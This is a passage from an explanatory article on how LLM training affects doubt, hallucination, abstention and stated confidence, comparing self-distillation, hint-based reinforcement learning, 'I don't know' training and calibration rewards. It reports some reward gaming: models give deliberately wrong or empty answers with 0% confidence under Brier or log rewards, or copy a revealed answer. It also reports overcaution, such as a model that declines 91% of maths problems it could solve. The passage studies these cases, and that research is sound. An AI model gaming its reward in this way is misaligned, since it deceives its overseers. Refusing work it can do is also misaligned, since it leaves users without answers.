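| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The solution without its thinking | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A reply written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, thinking included | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Much of the fall from 182.5 to 8.8 comes from shorter replies, but the rate per thousand tokens also fell by two thirds.

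Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct replies it had written unaided and another on 800 correct replies it had written with the full solution in view. On AIME24, the 2024 edition of a hard American school math competition, the original model scored 54.79%, the copy trained on unaided replies scored 51.04%, and the copy trained on solution-guided replies scored 20.21%. On MATH500, an easier test, the three models scored 92%, 91% and 66%, respectively. Both training sets contained only correct answers, so wrong answers can't explain the drop.

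Replies were also about 12,000 tokens long in one training set and 2,000 in the other, so the damage might come from cutting reasoning short rather than from removing doubt. To separate the two causes, Kim and colleagues trained the model with GRPO and penalised the ten doubt words directly. Accuracy fell, but by less than under self-distillation with the solution in view. This suggests that removing doubt causes some of the harm, but the penalty also shortened the replies, so the experiment only partly separates the two causes.

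Kim and colleagues picked problems that the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts, so it didn't reliably get any of them wrong. A model that sometimes solves a problem has useful doubts that training could remove. On the moon question it may express no doubt already, and the hinted rationale would then replace a confident wrong answer with a confident correct one. The damage Kim and colleagues found would still matter if training on such rationales made the model less careful on other questions.

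STaR reveals only the final answer, which is a much smaller hint than a full solution. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) compared giving no hint, the final answer, and a full demonstration. A model that thinks at length showed fewer signs of uncertainty and changed direction less often with each increase in information, while an ordinary instruction-following model barely changed in either respect. GPT-J never wrote long passages of self-correction, so the STaR experiments could hardly have revealed this problem.

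### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

In a newer method, the model doesn't have to imitate finished hinted rationales. The model, called the student, writes its own attempt from the question alone. A copy of the model, called the teacher, reads the same attempt with the correct solution in its prompt. Training then moves the student's prediction of each next token towards the teacher's by reducing

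$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $c$ is the solution, $y_{<t}$ is the attempt so far, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the student has written "so we see a" and is about to add "new moon". The teacher, which has the answer, gives "full" a higher probability at that point, and training moves the student the same way. Unlike a binary reward, this correction reaches the student even if all its attempts are wrong.

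This method is a form of self-distillation, and it can also suppress doubt. When Kim and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with a version called SDPO, using full solutions, its AIME24 score fell by about 40% in relative terms. GRPO raised the score from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO also concentrated the model's next-token probabilities on fewer options, so it changed more than the model's wording.

One AIME24 problem illustrates the difference. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the numbers read across the rows add up to 999 and the numbers read down the columns add up to 99. The SDPO-trained model correctly found that each column's digits must sum to 9 and that the top row's digits must sum to 8. It then ignored the top-row condition, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. The GRPO-trained model kept checking its constraints, counted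 only the grids whose top row sums to 8, and got the correct answer, 45.

Results in chemistry favor self-distillation. SDPO's developers got higher accuracy and much shorter replies with it than with GRPO. Kim and colleagues accept this result and attribute it to the narrow range of questions. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types. Their mathematics set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and they tested on competition problems outside it.

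They checked this explanation by varying the number of mathematics problems used in training. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on those problems with replies up to eight times shorter. With 512, it did worse than GRPO. SDPO hurt performance on unseen competition problems most when the training set was smallest. A trainer who corrects a few questions this way could therefore see excellent results on those questions and miss a decline elsewhere.

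It isn't even clear that the solution is what helps. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) varied what the teacher saw. The teacher could think at length, while the student had to answer directly during training. They then tested the student with thinking switched on. These are the gains for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, on problems similar to those in training:

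| What the teacher saw | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.7 |
| The correct answer | 2.4 |
| A polished solution | 3.1 |

Most of the gain came without a solution. The extra 1.3 points from a polished solution could be chance, since the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The largest gains came on problems that the model had failed in all four direct attempts, but the untrained model solved these problems 62% of the time when it could think first, so self-distillation seems to have made an existing ability easier to use. When the student wrote long, thinking-style attempts during training instead of short ones, its scores fell.

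### Keeping the doubt

The simplest fix is to ask the model to express uncertainty even though it can see the solution. When Kim and colleagues did this, doubt words rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per reply, still far below the 182.5 the model used without the solution. Training with this prompt worked slightly better than training without it but still greatly reduced accuracy.

Changing the teacher's prompt may work better. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) found that when the prompt included the model's own earlier thinking, reasoning grew longer over training and accuracy was highest. Without that thinking, the model's reasoning shrank towards nothing, and an expert's demonstration made it shrink even more. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) combined the teacher's corrections with a reward for the student's own correct answers, which outperformed distillation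 alone.

Models can also express this certainty as a number. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models state their confidence after each answer, then trained them with a teacher that saw a demonstration. On science questions, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence rose from 90% to 97% while its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore narrowed from 59 to 48 points, although Zhang, Peng and colleagues describe the result as worsening overconfidence.

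Their results on a second task, which involved using software tools, are more worrying. The chance that a correct answer received a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%, so the stated confidence became nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Their remedy keeps the teacher's guidance on the reasoning but replaces the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate over several attempts. This raised the 9% to 56% without reducing accuracy. On the moon question, the student's success rate would start near zero, so the model would learn to state a very low confidence until it began to get the answer right.

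### Hints for problems the model never solves

STaR's idea is also used in reinforcement learning, where a hint can help a model reach a correct answer when every answer in a group is wrong. *GHPO* (2025) describes a problem that a model kept failing under ordinary GRPO until a hint taken from the solution led it to a correct answer. Hints have also been used in larger training runs. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), Baidu trained ERNIE 5.0 with partial sketches of the reasoning on hard questions and made these hints less frequent as training went on.

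In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran one of the strictest tests. They collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a reference solution (for example, one written by a person) from which the model could reach the correct answer at least once. They trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings, then tested it without hints on the training problems and on two 2025 competitions, AIME and the harder HMMT. The scores are average accuracy on a single attempt.

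| Training | Hard training problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the full reference solutions | 2.0% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, hard problems | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| The same with hints | 15.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| The same with hints | 14.0% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

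Ordinary reinforcement learning did surprisingly well when the training set contained only hard problems, because the model still occasionally solved one by luck and could learn from it. The hints helped most when easy problems made up the bulk of the training set, as they usually do in practice. Without hints, the model improved on the easy problems but made little progress on the hard ones. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions did badly on every measure, so the benefit came from letting the model finish the solutions itself.

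The skill carried over slightly to new problems. Each competition has 30 problems, so the hints added about one correct answer on AIME and two on HMMT when the model trained only on hard problems. When the training also included easy problems, the hints added none on AIME and one on HMMT. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) found a similar effect with a method that adjusts the length of the solution opening as the model improves. Accuracy on unseen problems without hints kept rising after ordinary GRPO had levelled off.

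### What makes a hint carry over

A hint helps later only if the model learns something it can use without the hint. Qu and colleagues tested this by telling the model not to repeat or rephrase the opening it had received as a hint. With this instruction, the model did better on problems with hints and worse on the same problems without them. Their explanation is that restating and rechecking the opening lets the model practise steps it could also reach by itself, and if it silently builds on the opening instead, it learns only how to finish.

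Training methods differ over whether to remove the hint before updating the model. STaR removes it, so the model learns to answer the question alone. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *MENTOR* (2026) leave it in the prompt and rely on the improvement carrying over to the question without it. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) generates attempts with a hint but adjusts the training objective because the model will have to answer without one. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against introducing the hint with a phrase such as "Here is a hint", because the model then tends to begin with "Given the hint", which makes no sense once the hint is gone.

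*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares hints that reveal different amounts. Its method is the closest to STaR, because the model writes its own hints from the correct answer. The model first explains why the answer is right, then condenses the explanation into a general cue about the knowledge required. During training, it sees this cue only after all its attempts at a problem have failed. General cues worked best, followed by the first quarter of a solution, then a full explanation of why the answer is right, and last the answer itself, which the model can copy to earn the reward.

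The option that came third, a full explanation, is very similar to STaR's hinted rationale. Chen, Peng and colleagues found the Billy problem again in a much newer model, whose explanations often gave the answer away, for instance by rejecting an approach because it didn't lead to the known answer.

With general cues, average accuracy on six tests was 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than with GRPO, depending on the model. Chen, Peng and colleagues also argue that hints let a model solve questions it previously could not. Before training, Meta's small model Llama 3.2 3B answered 67% of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. The share was 70% after training with the model's own hints and 95% after training with hints from a stronger model.

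This evidence is weaker than it looks because GPQA questions have four options, and a model guessing at random would almost certainly pick the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A higher score may only mean that the model varies its guesses more. Its average single-attempt accuracy was 28.0% after GRPO and 28.4% with the stronger model's hints, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The hints may have made the model repeat some wrong answers less consistently without teaching it the science.

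All these methods also depend on the model having most of the necessary knowledge. Qu and colleagues point out that when it doesn't, a partial solution may not be enough. An obscure birthday is the extreme case, because no chain of reasoning leads to the date, and a model asked to explain it would have to invent one. The moon question is more promising, since the model has probably learned where moonlight comes from. A trainer can test whether the explanation taught the geometry by asking which moon we see when the moon is between the earth and the sun. The answer is "a new moon", and a model that has only learned to replace "new" with "full" will get it wrong.

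## Say "I don't know"

A trainer can also teach the model to answer the moon question with "I don't know". The best argument for this is that if the model would be right only once in a thousand tries, its answer is worth almost nothing to the person who asked and may harm them. "A new moon" would give them a false belief and a plausible reason to hold it, whereas "I don't know" leaves them no worse off than before, and they can look the answer up. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) adds that saying "I don't know" makes the model's remaining answers more useful, because people can trust them without checking elsewhere.

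The argument for "I don't know" is stronger for obscure facts, because nobody can teach a model every birthday, whereas a trainer with the answer key could just teach it "a full moon". A model that has learned to recognize what it doesn't know could also abstain on birthdays that no trainer looked at.

### When an answer is worth giving

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify some inputs. The system estimates the probability of each class and gives an answer only if the highest probability reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a refusal.

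For a language model, suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, where $L$ is the penalty for an error. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then scores on average

$$p - L(1-p) = (1+L)\,p - L$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. The table applies these penalties to the earlier example of ten questions, six of which the model gets right. Abstaining on every question scores 0 at any penalty.

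| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Answers everything | Answers only at 80% confidence | Abstains on exactly the four errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 75% | −6 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 90% | −30 | −5 | 6 |

At a penalty of 9, even the model's most confident answers fall below the threshold, so it does best to abstain on every question.

When a model reliably gets a question wrong, almost any penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining score better. If the model is right once in a thousand tries, the penalty $L$ only has to exceed about 0.001. But Chow's rule needs the true probability of being right, and the model has only its own estimate. In the example, it gives "a new moon" with 80% confidence, so under the rule it would answer at penalties of 1 and 3, with no way to find out that it should abstain.

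A binary reward is the case $L = 0$. An answer then scores $p$ on average and an abstention scores 0, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing someone's birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and "I don't know" always scores zero. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best choice, because whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer, at least one answer has some chance of being right.

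### Tests that pay for guesses

Kalai and colleagues blame both the rewards used to train models and the tests used to compare them. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores, so a scoring rule that favors guessing influences models even if nobody trains on the test. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and its grading instructions could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements.

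Ranking two OpenAI models by accuracy alone puts o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made nearly four times as many errors on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first comparison came from declining to guess.

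They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A question might include the rule that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. If errors carry no penalty, the question includes an instruction to make a best guess. An equivalent rule rewards abstaining, with 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives 1, 0 and $-t/(1-t)$, and the last of these equals $-L$. So a test that gives 75% credit for "I don't know" sets the same incentive as one that deducts 3 points for an error.

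### The SimpleQA experiment

To test the proposal, Kalai and colleagues asked whether each way of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. (On the moon question the two answers would agree, so this check would let the error through.) They ran the test on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. These are the average scores per question for GPT-5:

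| Scoring | GPT-5 alone | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Rule not stated, no penalty (ordinary accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Rule stated, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Rule stated, penalty of 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The first two rows imply that the safeguard cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions and correct answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With the rule stated and a penalty of 1, it raises the score from 0.18 to 0.30, so the developer would keep it. The other three models showed the same pattern.

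The safeguard looks good mainly because of the penalty. With a penalty of 1, it looks good whether or not the question states the rule. Stating the rule also raises the score in the column for GPT-5 alone, from 0.05 to 0.18, because the model adjusts to the stakes. The result for "rule stated, no penalty" is less informative because Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure there. The instructions told the model never to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead.

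Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at the higher penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have done better. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, even though its instructions were to answer only when it was more than 75% sure.

Earlier models hardly reacted to stated penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, though they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. Some did react on GPQA, a much harder science test, where GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 5% with no penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100. The four newer models in the SimpleQA test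 all abstained more as the threshold rose, so models seem to have become better at adjusting to penalties, but their negative scores show that they were still poor at it.

One of Mohamadi and colleagues' examples also shows how hard such errors are to count. DeepSeek-V3 had to calculate the combined salaries of two people. Before any raise, one earned $40,000, which was 30% more than the other. The model wrote that the problem gave only one person's raise, 40%, and that "I don't know" would be the safest answer, but it then answered $99,076.92, which the grader marked wrong. That total is correct if both salaries rose by 40%, so the model may have lost points for a reasonable answer to an ambiguous question.

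### Writing "I don't know" into the training data

If instructions aren't enough, a trainer can fine-tune the model to admit ignorance. The model first answers the training questions, and the trainer then changes the target reply to "I don't know" for each question the model got wrong.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asked the model each question once and compared its answer with the key. The main method keeps the correct answer in the training data for every question and adds a follow-up asking whether the model is sure it answered accurately from its own knowledge. The target reply is "I am sure" if the model's first answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. On the moon question, the training text would contain both "a full moon" and "I am unsure". A variant replaces the answer itself with an expression of uncertainty.

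They trained three early open models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. On MMLU exam questions in subjects from the training data, the largest model scored 68.9% with their method, compared with 51.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. The 7-billion model gained less than one point, and the smallest scored about 25% with either method. The largest model's gain may partly reflect a bad result for ordinary fine-tuning, which left it with a lower score than the 7-billion model.

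A single failed attempt is also weak evidence that a model can't answer a question. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions from the Llama 2 chat models. If the share of correct answers reached a chosen cut-off, they trained the model to give one of its own correct replies, and otherwise to apologize for not being able to answer. In another version, they used all ten answers as separate training examples and replaced each wrong one with an apology. A question the model got right nine times in ten would then appear nine times with the correct answer and once with an apology, so the training data included some information about how well the model knew the answer.

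They also proposed a way to measure the result. The prudence score looks at the questions that the model got wrong or declined before training and still doesn't answer correctly, and gives the share that it now declines. The over-conservativeness score looks at the questions it used to answer correctly and gives the share that it now declines. The honesty score combines them:

$$S_{\text{honesty}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(S_{\text{prudence}} + (1 - S_{\text{over-conservativeness}})\big)$$

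In the ten-question example, a model using the 80% cut-off declines three of the four questions it would get wrong, for a prudence of 75%, and two of the six it would get right, for an over-conservativeness of 33%. Its honesty score is 71%. A model that answers everything and a model that declines everything both score 50%. Yang and colleagues report that prompting was not enough to improve honesty, but that fine-tuning clearly raised the honesty score with little loss of helpfulness on other tasks.

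Later work found that the habit doesn't always carry over well to new questions. In *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024), supervised fine-tuning for honesty often generalised poorly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of R-Tuning that drew 256 answers to each training question and relabelled it "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong, which closely fits the definition of a reliably wrong question. After this training on factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B declined 91% of the problems in a school mathematics test. Before training, it had solved 83% of the problems.

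Fixed labels are one possible reason for such failures. Before training starts, the trainer decides which questions the model can't answer, and the labels stay the same even if the model improves. Supervised fine-tuning also never shows the model what happens when it abstains on a question it could have answered.

### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning with a three-way reward avoids fixed labels, because it scores whatever the model says at each point in training. Wei and colleagues used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, answering has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

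Suppose the model answers "new moon" in seven of eight attempts at the moon question and says "I don't know" in the other. A binary reward would give this group no signal. Under the three-way reward, the abstention has an advantage of about +2.6, the same as a single correct answer would get under a binary reward.

If a group also contains correct answers, the effect depends on how many there are. With $c$ correct and $w$ wrong answers among $G$ attempts, the average reward is

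$$\bar{r} = \frac{c - Lw}{G}$$

An abstention scores 0, so training makes it more probable when this average is negative, which happens when

$$\frac{c}{c+w} < \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

Group-relative training therefore applies Chow's threshold automatically, using the share of correct answers in the group as its estimate of $p$. As the model gets better at a question, the same reward begins to discourage abstaining on it. The estimate of $p$ comes from the answer key rather than the model's own confidence, so it would be close to zero for the moon question.

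The method still requires the model to abstain at least once. Wei and colleagues told the model in every prompt that it could say "I don't know", and Llama 3.1 8B did so on about 8% of questions before training. A model that never abstains on the moon question would have to learn to do so from other questions.

They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on its test questions:

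| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the binary reward, the three-way reward lowered correct answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points. The trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. Correct answers fell more when the model had to answer from memory. Across four sets of questions without web pages, they fell on average from 36.7% to 31.0%, while wrong answers fell from 63.3% to 20.5%.

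Wei and colleagues also tested models on difficult questions that almost none of their methods answered correctly, which are the closest match to questions a model reliably gets wrong. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 84.5% of them and got the other 15.5% wrong, while models trained to maximise accuracy got nearly all of them wrong. This is good evidence that a model can be trained to abstain on questions it can't answer. But these questions came with web pages, and it may be easier for a model to recognise that the pages don't contain an answer than to recognise that its own recall is unreliable.

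Rewarding abstention specifically on the questions the model had failed 256 times didn't help. The score, correct answers minus wrong ones, was 32.7 with this reward and 37.2 without it. Wei and colleagues suggest that the list of failed questions went out of date as the model learned.

The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. If abstaining scores $a$ while correct and wrong answers still score +1 and −1, the threshold is $(1+a)/2$. They tried three values:

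| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for "I don't know" works best, but their score subtracts as much for an error as it adds for a correct answer, which is the tradeoff that a reward of 0 trains for. If an error subtracts three times as much, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 does best, as the theory predicts. The right reward therefore depends on how bad errors are in the model's intended use.

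### Different penalties, different models

Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models with different penalties for wrong answers, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They scored a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, with $L$ between 0 and 20.

The first test used logic puzzles about an island where each inhabitant either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model must work out which inhabitants are liars. With no penalty for wrong answers, Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined to answer. With penalties of 1 to 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. The models declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, though the prompt didn't indicate difficulty. With a penalty of 20, the model declined every puzzle.

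On one hard puzzle, the model trained without a penalty wrote that it thought it was stuck, then gave a wrong answer anyway. The model trained with a penalty of 1 reached a similar point and wrote "I don't know". Wrong answers on that puzzle fell from 48% to 8% of attempts.

They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics and the smaller model on multiple-choice medical questions:

| Penalty | Threshold | Math: right | Math: wrong | Math: abstained | Medicine: right | Medicine: wrong | Medicine: abstained |
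|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% |

In mathematics, a penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the errors and lowered correct answers by less than one point. The tradeoff was much worse in medicine, where a penalty of 5 removed 49 points of wrong answers but also 44 points of right ones. The small model could correctly answer only about half of the medical questions, and it could rarely justify the 83% confidence that this penalty requires for an answer.

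The mathematics model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained mostly on problems it was bad at. It usually declined 154 of the 2,538 test problems. The model trained without a penalty, which almost never abstained, got only 34% of those 154 right, compared with 88.5% overall. Since 34% is below the 50% threshold, declining them was the better policy on average. But 34% is also far above the success rate on a reliably wrong question, so this result mainly shows that a model can learn to avoid problems it finds hard. A model that answers the moon question the same way every time shows no sign of finding it hard.

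### The case for a best guess

Many people would rather have a guess than "I don't know". As Kalai and colleagues concede, people seldom say how sure they want a model to be, so the model has no stated threshold for when to answer. If a trainer sets the threshold at 50% confidence for everyone, the model will annoy people who want ideas for a crossword and still mislead people who need a drug dose.

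People can also check a guess. Let $c$ be the cost of checking an answer, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. If the person checks every answer before using it, a wrong guess costs only the check, and guessing is worthwhile when

$$p - c > 0$$

The threshold is then $c$. According to Mohamadi and colleagues, checking can take from milliseconds for trivia to hours for a formal proof. When a program can check answers almost instantly, even a question the model reliably gets wrong can be worth attempting. With a success rate of one in a thousand, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one correct answer, which the program will find. If the model had learned to say "I don't know" instead, the program would have no answers to check.

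A wrong answer can also contain useful work. In the physics problem described earlier, GPT-5.6-Sol found the right three numbers every time and then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. A physicist reading the solution could have fixed the last line in seconds, but not if the model had only answered "I don't know."

Defenders of abstention can fairly reply to the first point that a model that always answers also applies a confidence threshold, zero, which nobody chose for the user's benefit. Kalai and colleagues consider 50% arguably a better default, though they agree that no single value suits every question. Inventing a weight limit for an elevator is far more dangerous than inventing a meaning for an acronym. Ideally one model would adjust its threshold to the stakes, but this has proved difficult to train. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single mathematics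 model on varying penalties and stated the current penalty in each prompt, its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty.

The argument from checking is strong when a program does the checking and weak otherwise. Someone who asks about the moon is unlikely to check an answer that comes with a neat explanation, and if they do look it up, having heard "a new moon" first doesn't help them. On a question the model reliably gets wrong, $p$ is close to zero, so a guess isn't worth giving if checking it takes a person any real effort.

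An "I don't know" can also show which problems need more effort. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each mathematics problem first to the most cautious model, trained with a penalty of 10. If it returned "I don't know", they passed the problem to the next most cautious, and so on down to the model that always answers. This chain got 90.0% of the problems right with an average of 1.6 queries. The usual method, taking the most common of 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty, got 91.1%. The chain nearly matched it with a tenth of the queries because it made further queries only after an "I don't know". Its last step also added errors, and 10% of the final answers were wrong. Stopping one step earlier left 6.9% wrong and 4.6% unanswered, which a person could take over.

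R-Tuning's main method is a compromise in which the model gives its best answer and then says whether it is sure. Someone who reads "A new moon. I am unsure" has an answer to check and a reason to check it. But "I am unsure" can describe anything from an answer with an even chance of being right to one that is almost certainly wrong, and a person deciding whether to rely on the answer would want to know which.

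## Answer and state how likely the answer is to be right

A model can state the probability that its answer is right instead of saying "I am unsure", as in "A new moon, with a 3% chance of being right." This gives people more information than a refusal, which doesn't include a best guess. They can treat any answer below a threshold they choose as a refusal, so the trainer doesn't have to pick one threshold for everyone. In the ten-question example, someone doing a crossword can use all ten answers, even those marked 40%, while someone who needs to be 75% sure keeps only the five marked 80%.

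The idea of training a model to do this goes back at least to 2022, when Lin, Hilton and Evans published *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), they fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict its confidence in an answer, using measured accuracy as the target. Damani and colleagues use reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence.

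### Why an honest number scores best

A scoring rule grades a stated confidence once the outcome is known. Statisticians call the rule proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score. The best-known example is the Brier score, $(q - z)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average Brier score is

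$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The model can't change the first term by stating a different number, and the second is zero only when $q = p$, so overconfidence and underconfidence both make the score worse.

As the only reward, the Brier score fails badly, because a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer on purpose with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried it on a model they had already trained for accuracy, the model began to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), therefore adds a point for being right:

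$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

An answer given with 80% confidence earns 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong. On average, the reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

so an honest model, with $q = p$, earns $p^2$. An answer that is 60% likely to be right then earns 0.36 and one that is 30% likely earns 0.09, so the likeliest answer remains the best choice. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which is never better than an honest attempt.

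Other proper scoring rules don't all have this property. The logarithmic score gives $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Combined with a point for being right, it pays an honest model

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.3$ this comes to 0.30 − 0.36 − 0.25, or about −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model scores higher by not trying to answer correctly.

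Damani and colleagues produced this behavior in a toy task, where a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. The model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid option with 0% confidence, while the one trained with RLCR predicted 34% of the draws correctly. On ordinary questions the gap in accuracy was much smaller, at 59.5% for the logarithmic score and 62.1% for RLCR.

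It can also do serious harm on real questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions about sets of paragraphs, some of which were missing relevant paragraphs. They calculate that under the logarithmic reward, an honest attempt is worthwhile only if it is more than about 65% likely to be right. Doubling the Brier penalty has a similar effect, with a threshold of 50%.

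| Penalty subtracted from the point for a correct answer | Correct on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (binary reward) | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some of its replies were just "Unknown", with 0% confidence. A badly chosen reward therefore makes a model give up mainly on questions it usually gets wrong.

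### One reward for every threshold

RLCR's formula also follows from the idea that each user has a threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, start with a three-way reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for abstaining, which makes $t$ the threshold for answering. Suppose the model states a confidence $q$, and a program shows the answer to users whose threshold is below $q$ and "I don't know" to everyone else. If users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a right answer earns on average

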